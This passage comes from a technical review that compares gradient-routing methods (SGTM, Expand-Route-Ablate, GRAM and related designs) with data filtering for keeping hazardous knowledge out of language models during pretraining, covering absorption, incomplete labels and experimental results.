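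| Flagged wheat paper | Never reaches the model | Changes reserved parameters only | Nothing learned from the paper stays |

SGTM handles the forum post better than data filtering only if the reserved parameters store much of what the model learns from it. The algorithm doesn't guarantee this, because the model trains on the post normally, without masking.

Both methods lose the wheat paper, but SGTM may lose more. While the model trains on the paper, the reserved parameters learn something about wheat genetics. Through absorption, they may then also take in part of what the model learns from correctly unlabelled wheat papers, and ablation would erase that too. A filter has no such effect on similar documents. The false-alarm experiments in the Spanish setting can't reveal this problem, because Shilov and colleagues chose the wrongly flagged English stories at random, whereas real false alarms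 would cluster in subjects that resemble the hazard.

SGTM also uses training time on the wheat paper that a filter would have freed for other text.

### The absorption argument

Cloud and colleagues explain in three steps why missed text might end up mainly in the reserved parameters.

1. Training on flagged text creates features in the reserved parameters that are useful for a broader subject than the flagged text itself. A hidden unit might respond to any discussion of viral proteins, for example.
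2. Those features are active when the model reads missed text on the same subject, and they improve its predictions.
3. With less error left to correct, the other parameters have less reason to learn the same features.

A missed document changes the ordinary parameters less when the reserved parameters already help the model predict its text. Raising the correct token's score lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If p is 0.2, the rate is 0.8. If the reserved parameters have already raised p to 0.99, the rate is 0.01, so the missed document pushes the ordinary parameters only 1/80 as hard.

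A toy calculation shows what this implies when labels are incomplete. Let a be the amount of one hazardous fact that the ordinary parameters hold, and b the amount that the reserved parameters hold. The model knows the fact fully when a + b = 1, and each passage that mentions it closes a small part of the remaining gap. A flagged passage raises only b. A missed passage raises both, and raises a by k times as much as b. If a share m of the passages are missed, in random order, a grows km times as fast as b, and training ends with

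a = km / (1 + km).

Ablation removes b and leaves a.

| Share of passages missed | Filtering | SGTM, k = 5 | SGTM, k = 1 | SGTM, k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 9% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 100% | 50% | 17% | 4% |
| 50% | 100% | 71% | 33% | 9% |

Each entry is the share of the fact that the finished model still holds. Filtering scores 100% throughout because the model eventually learns the fact from the missed passages if they repeat it often enough. With less repetition, filtering would leave the model with less of the fact.

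The outcome depends mainly on k, the speed at which the ordinary parameters learn from missed text relative to the reserved ones. Ordinary parameters outnumber reserved ones by more than 50 to 1, which alone would make k large, but specialisation lowers it. The gradient for a hidden unit's row of W₂ is proportional to how strongly the unit responds, so training on a virology document mostly changes the units that respond strongly to virology. Cloud and colleagues suggest that absorption may also strengthen the features that cause it, which would lower k further as training goes on.

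If this argument is right, SGTM can at best match filtering when recall is perfect, because there is no missed text to absorb. As recall falls, a filtered model should regain the knowledge quickly and an SGTM model more slowly, as Shilov and colleagues found when they hid labels. At very low recall, there may be too little flagged text to specialise the reserved parameters, and most of SGTM's advantage should disappear.

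The order of the passages should also matter. In the toy calculation, if the flagged passages come first, b reaches 1 and leaves nothing for a to learn. If the missed passages come first, a reaches k / (1 + k), which is half the fact when k is 1. Systematic errors have the same effect as putting the missed passages first, because a fact found only in missed documents has no flagged passages before them.

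Absorption should also affect harmless text that resembles the hazard. An unlabelled vaccine paper activates many of the same features as a paper on weaponising a virus, so ablation will remove some of what the model learned from both, whatever the value of k. In its summary of a later method in the same family, Anthropic warns that some abilities with both good and harmful uses might be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

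### Evidence for the separate steps

An experiment by Cloud and colleagues is relevant to the first step. They trained a 303-million-parameter model and, whenever it had to predict the token "California", restricted the updates in layers 6 to 18 to the weights that write one particular number in each token's list. After training, the tokens most closely associated with that number included "California", "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had restricted updates only for "California". Increasing the number made the model write about California. A narrow label can therefore give a reserved location a broader meaning. But the experiment doesn't test the third step, because the rest of the network may have learned just as much about Oregon as it would have without the restriction.

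The failure of a similar design supports the second step. DEMix, which Cloud and colleagues used for comparison, gives hazardous text a separate MLP in each layer and runs only one of the two at a time. A missed document goes through only the ordinary MLP, which learns everything because the hazardous-text MLP is off and can't reduce the error. DEMix removed the forget set only when every label was present. If the absorption argument is right, the reserved parameters have to be on whenever the model reads text that might be hazardous, as they are for SGTM's unlabelled stream.

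### The objection that ordinary parameters learn anyway

*Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* (Nardo, 2025) describes the reserved parameters as a path of least resistance. Since the model can use the hazardous knowledge stored there, it has "no pressure to duplicate" that knowledge elsewhere. When a filtered model trains on a document the filter missed, it can only store the knowledge in its general parameters.

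A commenter on Nardo's post, "the gears to ascension", called this the main crux and doubted it. Gradients travel backwards through the network, so those passing through the reserved parameters of a late layer also reach the ordinary parameters of earlier layers and train them to produce outputs that are useful to the reserved parameters. The early layers could gradually learn the hazardous material this way, and ablation would leave those layers unchanged. The commenter gave about a 63% chance that the model would still learn significantly more than a filtered one, suggesting a gap of at least 0.2 in log-probability. A gap of 0.2 makes the probability of the correct token about 22% higher.

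For flagged text, SGTM avoids the problem raised in Nardo's post and the comment by zeroing the gradients of the ordinary parameters in every layer. A gradient can then pass through an early layer without changing those parameters. Flagged text can still change any parameter left open to all text, such as the embeddings in the Spanish experiment. The post and comment appeared three months before SGTM and were about Cloud and colleagues' original design, which leaves some layers open to flagged text.

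The objection holds for missed text, because SGTM applies no masking to it. One reply is that the ordinary parameters learn only a little from this text. When Shilov and colleagues measured gradients in a trained model, Spanish text without any masking mainly changed the reserved parameters, relative to their size. This fits the absorption argument, although a small relative change across 98% of the model could still be important in total.

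The commenter also suggested fixing this by stopping gradients where they would pass from the reserved parameters to earlier layers. This needs no labels, so it would work on missed text. SGTM doesn't include it. With this change, earlier layers would no longer learn to produce useful inputs for the reserved parameters, which would then learn the hazard less well and leave more error for the ordinary parameters to correct. Gradients from missed text would also still reach the early layers through the ordinary parameters of later layers.

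Nardo raises a different limitation: the reserved part has to be large enough to hold the knowledge. This may be a problem for SGTM as Shilov and colleagues configured it. Before ablation, their Wikipedia model already had a compute penalty of 85% on biology. The reserved parameters had not learned biology well, which left plenty of error for the ordinary parameters to reduce when the model trained on biology in unlabelled articles.

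A looser configuration reduced the penalty before ablation to 30%. It reserved 256 hidden units and let all text update W₂'s output side and the embeddings. But more biology survived ablation. The penalty after ablation was 88%, compared with 99% for the standard configuration. Several settings changed together, so we can't tell how much of this came from the larger reserve and how much from the extra shared parameters.

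### Three designs compared

Cloud and colleagues' original method, Expand-Route-Ablate, differs from SGTM in where it masks gradients. In 2026, Roland and colleagues developed a third version, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which can remove several subjects separately.

| | Expand-Route-Ablate | SGTM | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved parameters | 64 extra hidden units in five of eight layers | 64 hidden units and one attention head in every layer | A small extra MLP per subject in every layer |
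| Flagged text | Weakens or reverses learning in the original units of those five layers | Changes reserved parameters only | Always changes its own module, and sometimes the ordinary parameters |
| Unlabelled text | Trains everything | Trains everything | Trains everything, including every module |
| Text known to be harmless | Trains everything | Reserved parameters off | Modules off, or one random module on |
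| After training | Delete the extra units, then fine-tune briefly | Set reserved parameters to zero | Delete the modules for unwanted subjects |

In **Expand-Route-Ablate**, the developer adds hidden units to the model, routes flagged text to them during training, and then ablates them. In the experiment on stories about trees, routing depended on each token as well as on the story's label. It was strongest for "tree", which appeared only in flagged stories, weaker for "bird", and almost absent for "the". After ablation, Cloud and colleagues repaired some of the damage by training the model on 64 harmless stories, usually for no more than two steps.

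The routing multiplies gradients by a chosen weight as they pass backwards through the network. A weight of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0 blocks them, and a negative weight reverses them. For the most strongly routed tokens, the weight in the original units was −0.75, so training made those units worse at predicting those tokens.

The ablated model may do badly because its original units learned to suppress certain words while the extra units learned to restore them, which Cloud and colleagues call a "tug of war". They compared the ablated model with one that had never seen the flagged stories. If suppression explained the result, the ablated model should have done worse than that model on the strongly routed tokens. Instead, it did better on those tokens and worse on the other tokens in the flagged stories. This counts against suppression as the main explanation, though they describe the measurements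 as preliminary.

**Why SGTM masks parameters.** Expand-Route-Ablate applies its weights to the gradients of activations, which are the outputs of hidden units. SGTM applies its mask to the gradients of the parameters themselves. Let z be the activations of the hidden units and g the gradient at the MLP's output. Then

```
gradient of W2 = zᵀ · g
gradient of z  = g · W2ᵀ
```

The gradients of W₁ and of every earlier layer depend on the gradient of z, but the gradient of W₂ doesn't. Blocking the gradient of z therefore still lets W₂ learn from flagged text, and ablation won't remove what its ordinary rows learn. It also removes part of the gradient that earlier layers would normally receive, which distorts training even for parameters the developer never meant to restrict. SGTM avoids both problems by backpropagating the full gradient and then discarding the part that belongs to ordinary parameters.

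We therefore expect SGTM to leave less hazardous knowledge behind and to damage general ability less. The comparisons by Shilov and colleagues are consistent with this. They also tested versions of SGTM that let flagged text update W₂ and W_O. These versions retained more general ability than standard SGTM but had a worse trade-off between general ability and forgetting, which we would expect if the extra shared parameters help with harmless subjects and also store some of the hazardous knowledge.

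In GRAM, each layer has one large core MLP, which is always on, and a small MLP module for each subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. The layer adds up the outputs of the MLPs that are on. A developer can train the model once, then delete different modules to produce versions that lack different subjects.

GRAM deliberately lets some flagged text train the ordinary parameters. A virology batch always updates the virology module, and it updates the other parameters in use with a fixed probability. Roland and colleagues set this probability at 30% or 50% in their main experiments. They also varied it in tests on fully labelled children's stories and measured compute ratios.

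| Chance that flagged text updates ordinary parameters | General stories | Removed topics | Kept topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 100% | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1.04 |

Sharing more improves the model's performance both on stories it is meant to learn and on stories it isn't. The amount of sharing also affects leakage, which compares what the ablated model has learned with the amount of missed text. Under GRAM, some of that learning comes from flagged text, so a high leakage figure wouldn't necessarily mean that absorption had failed.

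A second probability determines how often a random module is on while the model trains on harmless text. At zero, the core works well alone but badly when a module is on. At 100%, the core comes to depend on the modules, and its compute ratio on general stories falls to 0.79 when they are removed. Intermediate values give a ratio of about 0.93 with or without a module. SGTM's harmless stream serves the same purpose by regularly training the model without the reserved parameters.

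Unlabelled text is harder for GRAM, because the developer doesn't know which module a missed document belongs to. GRAM therefore keeps every module on and updates them all. In a post about the method, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues explain that this lets the relevant module learn from the document without anyone identifying it, and they report that unrelated modules learn far less. They infer this from how much performance drops when they delete the modules. The paper leaves a direct test of this absorption to future work.

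To make this work with half the labels missing, Roland and colleagues had to shrink each module from 10% of the size of an ordinary MLP to 1.25%, and reduce the core to 95%. They don't say why smaller modules worked better. One possible reason is that large modules absorb a lot of general knowledge when they are on for all unlabelled text, and the model loses that knowledge when the developer deletes the modules. Nardo's concern about capacity is a reason to make modules larger, so the best size is probably a compromise that depends on how much text is unlabelled.

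Some differences in retained ability come from how the training program groups text. The program usually adds up gradients from several small batches before each update. At 200 million parameters, Roland and colleagues compared updates built from one kind of text with updates that mixed harmless and hazardous batches but kept each module's gradients separate. Mixing raised GRAM's compute ratio on the subjects it was meant to keep from 0.75 to 1.11, while the ratio on removed subjects barely changed, from 0.70 to 0.69. An ordinary model also improved, from 0.76 to 1.00. Someone comparing two routing methods could easily mistake an effect of this size for an advantage of the design.

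### Separate storage for individual sources

In all three designs, someone must name the hazardous subject before training. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a related design that gives every source its own removable storage, so the developer can decide later what to remove.

Researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer has 500 shared hidden units, which are always on, and a pool of 8,000 "sink" units. Each article's title determines a fixed, random-looking set of 100 sinks that are on whenever the model reads that article. Two articles share one or two sinks on average. The developer removes an article by turning off its sinks.

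No gradients are masked, so the shared units can learn everything. Ghosal and colleagues argue that facts unique to one article still end up in that article's sinks, because training on other articles disrupts what the shared units have learned about the fact but interferes much less with the sinks. The sinks therefore learn the fact first. The shared units then receive little further pressure to learn it, and whatever they had learned fades. The absorption argument does not include this erosion. In the toy calculation, a never falls, but if other text erodes it, the reserved parameters can fill the gap and a will end up lower than the formula gives.

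In the tests, switching off an article's sinks removed most facts found only in that article and preserved facts that other articles also contained. The resulting model closely matched one trained without the article.

This design is better suited to removing one publisher's work than to removing hazardous knowledge. A title is always available, so training needs no classifier, but someone still has to find every hazardous source before removing it. A hazardous fact that appears in many articles also counts as shared knowledge, which the design is meant to keep. GRAM's restriction on flagged text is meant to address this case. If the classifier flags the documents containing a widely repeated fact, the restriction limits how often that fact can train the ordinary parameters.

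## Experiments that hide labels at random

Four research groups built training sets in which they knew where all the unwanted data was, then hid some of the labels at random. Each group compared a method that confines unwanted knowledge to removable parameters with a simple filter that deletes whatever data still has a label. The first method removed unwanted knowledge better in all four studies, but in the three studies of language models it left the model with somewhat less general ability than filtering with equally incomplete labels did.

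### Stories about trees

Cloud and colleagues trained 28-million-parameter models on 400,000 short children's stories. The forget set was the 20% of stories that contained "tree", "forest", "woodland" or one of their plurals. They varied the share of forget-set stories that had a label and trained at least five models for each setting. They treated unlabeled forget-set stories as harmless, both during training and in the brief repair after ablation. The test stories always had correct labels.

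The team measured removal by how much a method raised the loss on tree stories. For Expand-Route-Ablate, this is the loss after ablation and repair minus the loss before. For filtering, it is the loss of a model trained on the stories left after filtering minus the loss of a model trained on all the stories, which was 1.47.

Whenever some labels were missing, Expand-Route-Ablate raised the loss on tree stories more than filtering did. To check whether deleting hidden units alone would raise the loss, the team trained a control model with the same extra units but no routing. Deleting its extra units hardly changed the loss on either kind of story, so the effect came from the routing.

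Routing also raised the loss on the other stories, and the increase grew with the amount of text the team routed. More labels therefore increased both removal and damage. Cloud and colleagues say the balance between the two is hard to control because it depends on which text the developer routes, which part of the network receives it, and how strongly the routing acts.

Samples from models trained on a larger set of 1.6 million stories illustrate the damage. When a prompt introduced a kind girl named Lily, the filtered model continued with an ordinary story about a teddy bear. The ablated model wrote that "she saw a sad boy sitting bald man sitting heart empty". When the prompt introduced a big oak tree, the filtered model wrote fluently but treated the tree as a person, and in one sample the tree was called Bob and went to a store to buy thread. The ablated model's grammar broke down, but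 its stories still had birds flying around and squirrels on a branch.

The samples are weak evidence, since there are only two for each model and prompt. But they suggest that some of the ablated model's high loss on tree stories comes from broken language, and that it may still retain information about trees that the filtered model never learned. High loss can come from either broken language or missing knowledge, so the advantage over filtering may be smaller than the losses imply.

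DEMix, the design with a separate MLP for hazardous text, did much worse. In every setting with missing labels, switching off that MLP lowered the loss on tree stories, so the model got better at the subject it was supposed to lack. This happened because the separate MLP had learned only from the labelled tree stories, while the ordinary MLP that replaced it had learned from all the other stories, which were far more numerous and included the unlabelled tree stories.

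Roland and colleagues found that DEMix also performs poorly when every label is present. They tested it on children's stories with four small topics to separate from the rest. Its compute ratio was 0.25 on general stories and 0.18 on the topics it was meant to keep, compared with 0.94 and 0.95 for GRAM. DEMix has no MLP that all text can use, so each MLP has to learn basic language from its own share of the stories, which would be tiny for a rare hazard.

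### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM on a larger collection of children's stories in two languages. They aimed to train a 64-million-parameter model that was good at English and bad at Spanish. The English stories contained 466 million tokens, and Claude 3 Haiku translated all of them into Spanish. The translations contained 718 million tokens because the tokenizer, built mainly for English, splits Spanish into smaller pieces.

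The team then moved a chosen share of the Spanish stories into SGTM's unlabelled data, which also held most of the English stories. For the filtering comparison, they removed the Spanish stories that were still labelled and trained for one pass on everything else.

Filtering became much less effective as soon as it missed a few Spanish stories. SGTM's effectiveness declined far more slowly, and its loss on Spanish hardly changed until more than 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled. SGTM removed more knowledge of Spanish than filtering at every nonzero share of unlabelled Spanish the team tried. It also did better than Expand-Route-Ablate on both languages at every share, including zero, but its loss on English was higher than filtering's.

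The team looked most closely at the case where 1% of the Spanish was missed. By the end of training, SGTM's loss on Spanish was almost the same as a perfect filter's, while the loss of the filter that missed 1% was clearly lower. SGTM's final loss on English was about the same as the imperfect filter's loss 80% of the way through training.

Shilov and colleagues also compared the methods at equal English loss, using versions of each model saved during training. SGTM still had the higher loss on Spanish, so a general lack of training can't explain its poor Spanish.

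The 80% figure probably understates how much extra text SGTM needed to reach the same level of English. The learning rate (the size of each parameter adjustment) falls gradually over a run, and much of the final improvement comes near the end, so a filtered model saved at 80% misses that improvement. A filtered model trained on a schedule planned for a shorter run could probably have matched SGTM's English with even less text.

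The SGTM model also trained on about twice as many stories, because its data included all the Spanish and the filtered model's data included almost none. It therefore needed roughly two and a half times as many stories as the filtered model to reach the same English loss. The filtered model could have used the extra training for a second pass through its English text, which would probably have widened its lead on English. But that pass would also have repeated the Spanish the filter missed, making the removal of Spanish less effective.

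Most of this penalty arises because Spanish is so common, and it would nearly disappear for a hazard that makes up 1% of the corpus. The abundance of Spanish also affects how poorly filtering performs. The next table shows how much Spanish a filter leaves behind, calculated from the team's token counts.

| Share of Spanish missed | Spanish left in the filtered text | Spanish as a share of that text |
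|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 0% |
| 1% | 7 million tokens | 1.5% |
| 20% | 144 million tokens | 24% |
| 40% | 287 million tokens | 38% |

A filter with 80% recall produces a training set here that is almost a quarter Spanish, and it would be surprising if a model trained on that didn't learn Spanish. If a hazard made up 1% of a corpus, the same recall would leave about 0.2%. Even the filter that misses only 1% of the Spanish text leaves a training set that is more than 1% Spanish, which is more than the hazard's share before filtering.

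Even so, the test may not be too harsh on filtering, because 0.2% of a large developer's much bigger corpus could contain more hazardous tokens than all the Spanish in this experiment. Whether the share or the absolute amount matters more depends on how learning from rare text changes with model size. Until that is clear, the direction of the result is more informative than the exact share of missed labels at which filtering fails.

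### Varying false alarms as well as misses

Hiding Spanish labels changes recall but never produces false positives. Shilov and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in the same setting, varying recall and the false positive rate independently. For each combination, they put the corresponding shares of Spanish and English stories in the flagged stream. They kept a fixed 10% of the English as the harmless stream, compared with 25% in the main test. Then they trained one model with SGTM and one with filtering, and subtracted the filtered model's losses from the SGTM model's.

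Each cell in the resulting grid represents a possible classifier. A real classifier traces a curve across the grid as the developer changes its threshold.

Filtering matched SGTM on removal only when recall was perfect. SGTM had a higher loss on Spanish in most of the rest of the grid, and its advantage was largest at a recall of about 0.4 to 0.8. This fits the absorption argument, under which SGTM should have little advantage when recall is very low or very high. In between, the filtered model still trains on many Spanish stories that the labels missed, while SGTM has enough labelled Spanish to direct much of what the model learns from them into the reserved parameters.

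In the toy calculation in the previous section, SGTM's advantage was instead greatest when recall was nearly perfect, because the calculation assumed that a filtered model learns a fact completely from even a small share of missed passages. In the grid, filtering gets worse more gradually as recall falls. A developer whose classifier really has 98% recall may therefore gain less from SGTM than the largest differences in the grid. But the keyword search of O'Brien and colleagues has an estimated recall of roughly 51% to 91% on web text, as calculated above, which overlaps the range where SGTM helped most.

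SGTM had a higher loss on English than filtering across most of the grid. The gap shrank as recall fell and false alarms rose, probably because bad labels also hurt the filtered model. False alarms remove English text from its training data, and missed Spanish uses up some of a small model's capacity.

Compared with filtering, SGTM reduces general ability most when the classifier is accurate, which is when SGTM is least needed. With a mediocre classifier, SGTM removes more of the target knowledge than filtering does, and the extra loss of general ability is smaller.

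The grid compares the methods at the same threshold, but a developer wouldn't have to use the same threshold for both. The better of the two hypothetical classifiers from the discussion of strict filtering has these options, among others:

| Threshold | Recall | Share of harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 99% | 25% |
| Moderate | 90% | 4% |

A developer who filters might choose the strict threshold and accept losing a quarter of the harmless text. With SGTM, the same developer might choose the moderate threshold and rely on absorption to handle the larger number of missed documents. The useful comparison is therefore between the best filtered model and the best SGTM model that a given classifier allows. The grid has the data for this comparison, but the rule that filtering needs perfect recall to match SGTM applies only when both methods are compared at the same cell. It doesn't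 establish that filtering is the worse choice for every classifier with imperfect recall.

The grid also provides little evidence about classifiers with very low precision. Spanish is so common in the data that it makes up more than half of the flagged tokens at 80% recall, even if the classifier flags every English story. By the earlier estimate, only about 11% of the web text flagged by O'Brien and colleagues' keyword search was hazardous. If SGTM used those labels, the reserved parameters would train mostly on harmless biology, and ablation could remove a lot of knowledge the developer wanted to keep.

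### Technical subjects with half the labels missing

Roland and colleagues ran a test in which the text to remove was much rarer. They trained 400-million-parameter models on about 8 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code together added another 1%, or about 20 million tokens per subject. They then hid the labels on half of all the text, including the general text.

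They compared GRAM with filtering and with a method based on LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a trained model. The LoRA method trains a base model on general text, freezes it, and then trains a separate adapter on each technical subject. Removing an adapter should remove the model's knowledge of that subject. Both filtering and the LoRA method treated unlabelled text as general text, so both trained the main model on the unlabelled technical papers.

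The team used the same training compute for all three methods and trained three models with each. After removing all four subjects, they measured these compute ratios.

| Method | Labels available | Removed subjects | General text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | half | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Filtering | half | 0.85 | 0.99 |

The LoRA version also scored 0.85 on the removed subjects, no better than filtering. This makes sense because removing the adapters leaves a base model that has already learned from the unlabelled technical text.

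A filter with every label scored 0.92 on general text, lower than any method with half the labels. Roland and colleagues suggest that technical papers help a model with general text, so deleting all of them lowers its score. GRAM gets some of this benefit because it trains on the papers before removing the modules. It scored slightly lower on general text than the filter with half the labels, but higher than the filter with every label.

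We can compare the 0.60 with a rough estimate of what a perfect filter would score on the removed subjects, based on another of the team's experiments. At 200 million parameters and with all labels present, the LoRA version scored 0.61 on them. Its base model had trained only on general text, so a perfect filter would probably score about the same at that size, and somewhat lower at 400 million parameters. If so, GRAM with half the labels came fairly close to a perfect filter on removal, and most of the gap between 0.60 and 0.85 comes from knowledge that the ordinary filter let through.

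This result is stronger evidence for gradient routing than the Spanish test, because the subjects are rare, they share vocabulary with the general text, and the filter had as much compute as GRAM. But it depended on the smaller modules described earlier, and a developer who didn't know what share of labels was missing might not know which module sizes to choose.

When training GRAM, the team also sampled labelled technical text more often than unlabelled technical text, at four times the normal rate for Lisp code and three times for the other three subjects. As a result, about three-quarters of the virology text used in training was labelled, even though half of the virology papers had no label. This should help absorption, because the virology module gets more training for each unlabelled paper. A real developer could also do this, since repeating text that makes up 1% of a corpus adds little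 to the total amount of training. But the result is for hidden labels combined with extra repetition, and GRAM might have done worse without the repetition.

### Redirecting what a finished model has learned

*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that confines unwanted knowledge after training instead of during it. The method starts with an image classifier that has learned from corrupted examples, only some of which the developer has found, and aims to undo the effect of all of them.

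REM first adds new parameters to the finished model. It then trains the original parameters to get the known corrupted examples wrong, without using any other data. This weakens the corruption but also damages general accuracy. To repair the damage, REM trains on the full dataset again with the new parameters switched on. All the known corrupted examples use the same subset of the new parameters, while each other example uses its own random subset. The shared subset soon learns to predict the corrupted labels, so training pushes the original parameters less strongly to relearn them. At the end, the developer deletes the new parameters.

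Schoepf and colleagues tested three kinds of corruption, each affecting 1,000 images. They gave images random wrong labels, swapped the labels of two classes, or added a small visual trigger to images and labelled them all as the same class. For each kind, they varied the share of corrupted images identified to the method from 10% to 100%.

When half of the images with random wrong labels were identified for REM, the repaired model correctly classified 75% to 77% of all the mislabelled images and 89% to 90% of clean test images across three runs. The visual trigger was easier to remove. With half of the triggered images identified, the share that the original parameters assigned to the corrupted class fell from 99% to about 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes.

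Filtering corresponds here to deleting the known corrupted images and training a new model from scratch. The table averages the results for one type of network over all three corruptions and all ten discovery rates.

| Method | Corrupted images classified correctly | Clean test images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Retraining without the known images | 53.6% | 90.5% |
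| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

REM did much better on the corrupted images without losing accuracy on the clean ones. The methods ranked the same way when a second type of network was tested on photographs of house numbers. Confining knowledge to removable parameters therefore doesn't necessarily reduce general ability, even though SGTM and Expand-Route-Ablate both did. But correcting wrong labels differs from removing a body of knowledge, because REM's corrupted examples conflict with the rest of the data, whereas hazardous text mostly agrees with ordinary science.

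For language models, the more useful finding by Schoepf and colleagues is that retraining after deletion worked worst when the corrupted examples had something in common. A few missed images with the same trigger are enough to teach a model a rule about the trigger, which it then applies to every image that has it. A randomly mislabelled image teaches the model little beyond its own wrong label, so missing a few does limited damage.

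Spanish is at the regular end of this scale. Each missed story contains vocabulary and grammar that help the model with all the others. This weakens filtering but helps absorption, because the reserved parameters learn the same vocabulary and grammar from the flagged stories. Hazardous knowledge probably includes both regular patterns and isolated facts. The general principles of virology recur across many papers, while a particular laboratory protocol may appear in only one. If that paper is missed, both filtering and SGTM may leave the protocol in the model, even if SGTM works well on the principles.

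### How strong the filters were

The filtered models in these studies trained on every document without a forget label. SGTM and GRAM also used a set of text known to be harmless, which was a quarter of the English stories in the Spanish test and half of the general text in the GRAM test. The filtered models trained on this text too, but their training treated it like the rest of the data.

A developer with such a set could train on it alone. In the Spanish test, this would give about 116 million tokens of English and no Spanish. In the GRAM test, it would give about 4 billion tokens of general text, and the model could train on them twice with the same compute. In both tests, training on the set alone would remove the target knowledge as well as a perfect filter would. General ability would probably drop because the data would be less varied, but without the experiment we don't know whether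 it would fall below GRAM's 0.96. The comparison matters most for GRAM, where the reliable set is large enough that this alternative might work well.

The tree-story experiment doesn't have this problem. Expand-Route-Ablate and the filter both treated every unlabelled story as harmless, and the stories used for Expand-Route-Ablate's final repair could also include unlabelled tree stories. Expand-Route-Ablate still removed more than filtering did. A reliable set of harmless text therefore can't explain all of gradient routing's advantage, although it may explain some of SGTM's.

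In another experiment by Cloud and colleagues, gradient routing had a large advantage that shrank after a modest improvement to one of the baselines, though the setting is far from language models. They trained an agent to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost on a five-by-five grid, but the training program could identify the square the agent reached only some of the time. Gradient routing used the identified cases to build separate diamond and ghost modules, and the team then switched off the ghost module. With 5% of squares identifiable, this worked about as well as other methods did with six times as many. One of those methods rewarded the agent for reaching either square whenever the program couldn't tell them apart, and the agent learned to go to nearby ghosts in those cases. The researchers who later reproduced the experiment found that this agent did well early in training and then got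 worse. When they set aside some identified cases as a test and kept the version of the agent that scored best on them, the method performed mostly on par with gradient routing.

In the language-model tests, a developer could easily find most of the missed text by training a new classifier, though the experiments treat that text as something no filter can catch. When an experimenter hides labels at random, the remaining ones are a fair sample of everything the developer wants to remove. In the Spanish test with 20% missed, the developer would have 574 million tokens of labelled Spanish and a reliable set of English. A simple classifier trained on these could find nearly all the missing Spanish stories because the two languages are so different. The technical subjects would be harder to separate from general scientific papers, but a classifier trained on the labelled half would probably still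 find much of the unlabelled half.

This complicates the case for SGTM. If the text that a real classifier misses closely resembles the text it flags, a better classifier could find it and so improve filtering. If the missed text is very different, a better classifier may not find it, but there is also less reason to expect the reserved parameters to absorb it.

The best reply is that the language model in training may detect similarities that a smaller classifier misses. Developers have to run their classifier on the whole corpus, so they limit the cost by using a keyword search or a small model, as Chen and colleagues did. A forum post about altering a virus might contain none of the listed terms and share few of the features a small classifier uses to identify journal articles, yet activate the same features in a large language model as the flagged articles do. Absorption could then work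 on text that filtering misses, without the cost of running a second large model on the corpus. Experiments that hide labels at random can't show how much real text is like this, because they hide the labels of documents that are easy to classify as often as those of hard ones.

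## Experiments with systematic label errors: Wikipedia biology and virology words

When an experimenter hides labels at random, the missed text resembles the flagged text, but a real classifier tends to miss the same kinds of text repeatedly. Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM with a real classifier by removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Cloud and colleagues used much cruder labels and tried to remove virology by flagging only 20 words.

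### One topic per article

The Wikipedia models have 254 million parameters, and their training text contains 3.7 billion tokens. Wikipedia's own classifier scores every article on 64 topics, such as biology, chemistry, films and Eastern Europe. Shilov and colleagues labelled each article with its highest-scoring topic. Articles labelled biology formed the forget set and made up 3.7% of the tokens, or about 137 million.

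Many articles belong under several topics. The 64 topics come from volunteer editors, who form groups called WikiProjects and tag articles relevant to their subject. Johnson, Gerlach and Sáez-Trumper (2021), in *Language-agnostic Topic Classification for Wikipedia*, converted these tags into topics and found about 2.5 topics per English article. Some topics are nested, such as Eastern Africa within Africa, but a rule that keeps only one topic per article still discards a lot of real overlap.

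The rule also favours some topics over others. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Machine learning models/Production/Language agnostic link-based article topic* documents a related classifier for the same 64 topics. Each score measures the classifier's confidence that a topic applies, not how relevant the topic is, and places and biographies generally score higher than topics with vaguer boundaries. The classifier gives the article on the painter Frida Kahlo 0.86 for biography and 0.48 for visual arts, so the highest-score rule would label it a biography. An article about a virologist could get the same label, and a biology filter would then miss all the virology in it.

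Wikipedia's developers once used the highest-score rule themselves. They wrote on Wikimedia Phabricator, their task tracker, that the rule would probably stop working because the classifier recognises geography so accurately that most articles on local subjects would count as geography.

The labels in this experiment therefore have systematic errors. The classifier probably flags most articles on cell biology, but it regularly misses biology in articles about people and places.

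### Results against two filters

Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed articles labelled as biology. The strict filter also removed those labelled as medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, the topics most likely to contain biology. They trained all models for the same number of steps, ran each method three times, and tested the models on 5,000 held-out articles per topic. The table gives compute penalties relative to a model trained on everything.

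| Test articles | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The gap in the biology row is large on this scale, although the two values look close. An ordinary model would need about 5% of the full training compute to match the weak filter's model on biology, and only about 1% to match the SGTM model. The 1% figure is less certain because it is extrapolated from a curve whose smallest model took about 1.8% of the compute of the largest. The order of the methods doesn't depend on this extrapolation, because SGTM also had the highest raw loss on biology.

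Shilov and colleagues concede that filtering might be good enough in this setting because the penalties are so high for every method, but they doubt the same would be true for the largest models.

The penalties on general knowledge are negative because the filtered models did better than the model trained on everything. A filtered model that trains for the full number of steps trains more on other articles in place of the missing biology. Removing 3.7% of the text allows about 3.8% more training on the remaining text, which would explain roughly 4 of the weak filter's 10 points. The other points may come from capacity in a small model that is no longer used for biology, or from error in the fitted curve. The strict filter frees more training time and produces a larger gain.

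The paper's introduction gives SGTM's penalty on general knowledge as 6%, while its results section gives 5%. The difference is too small to affect the comparison.

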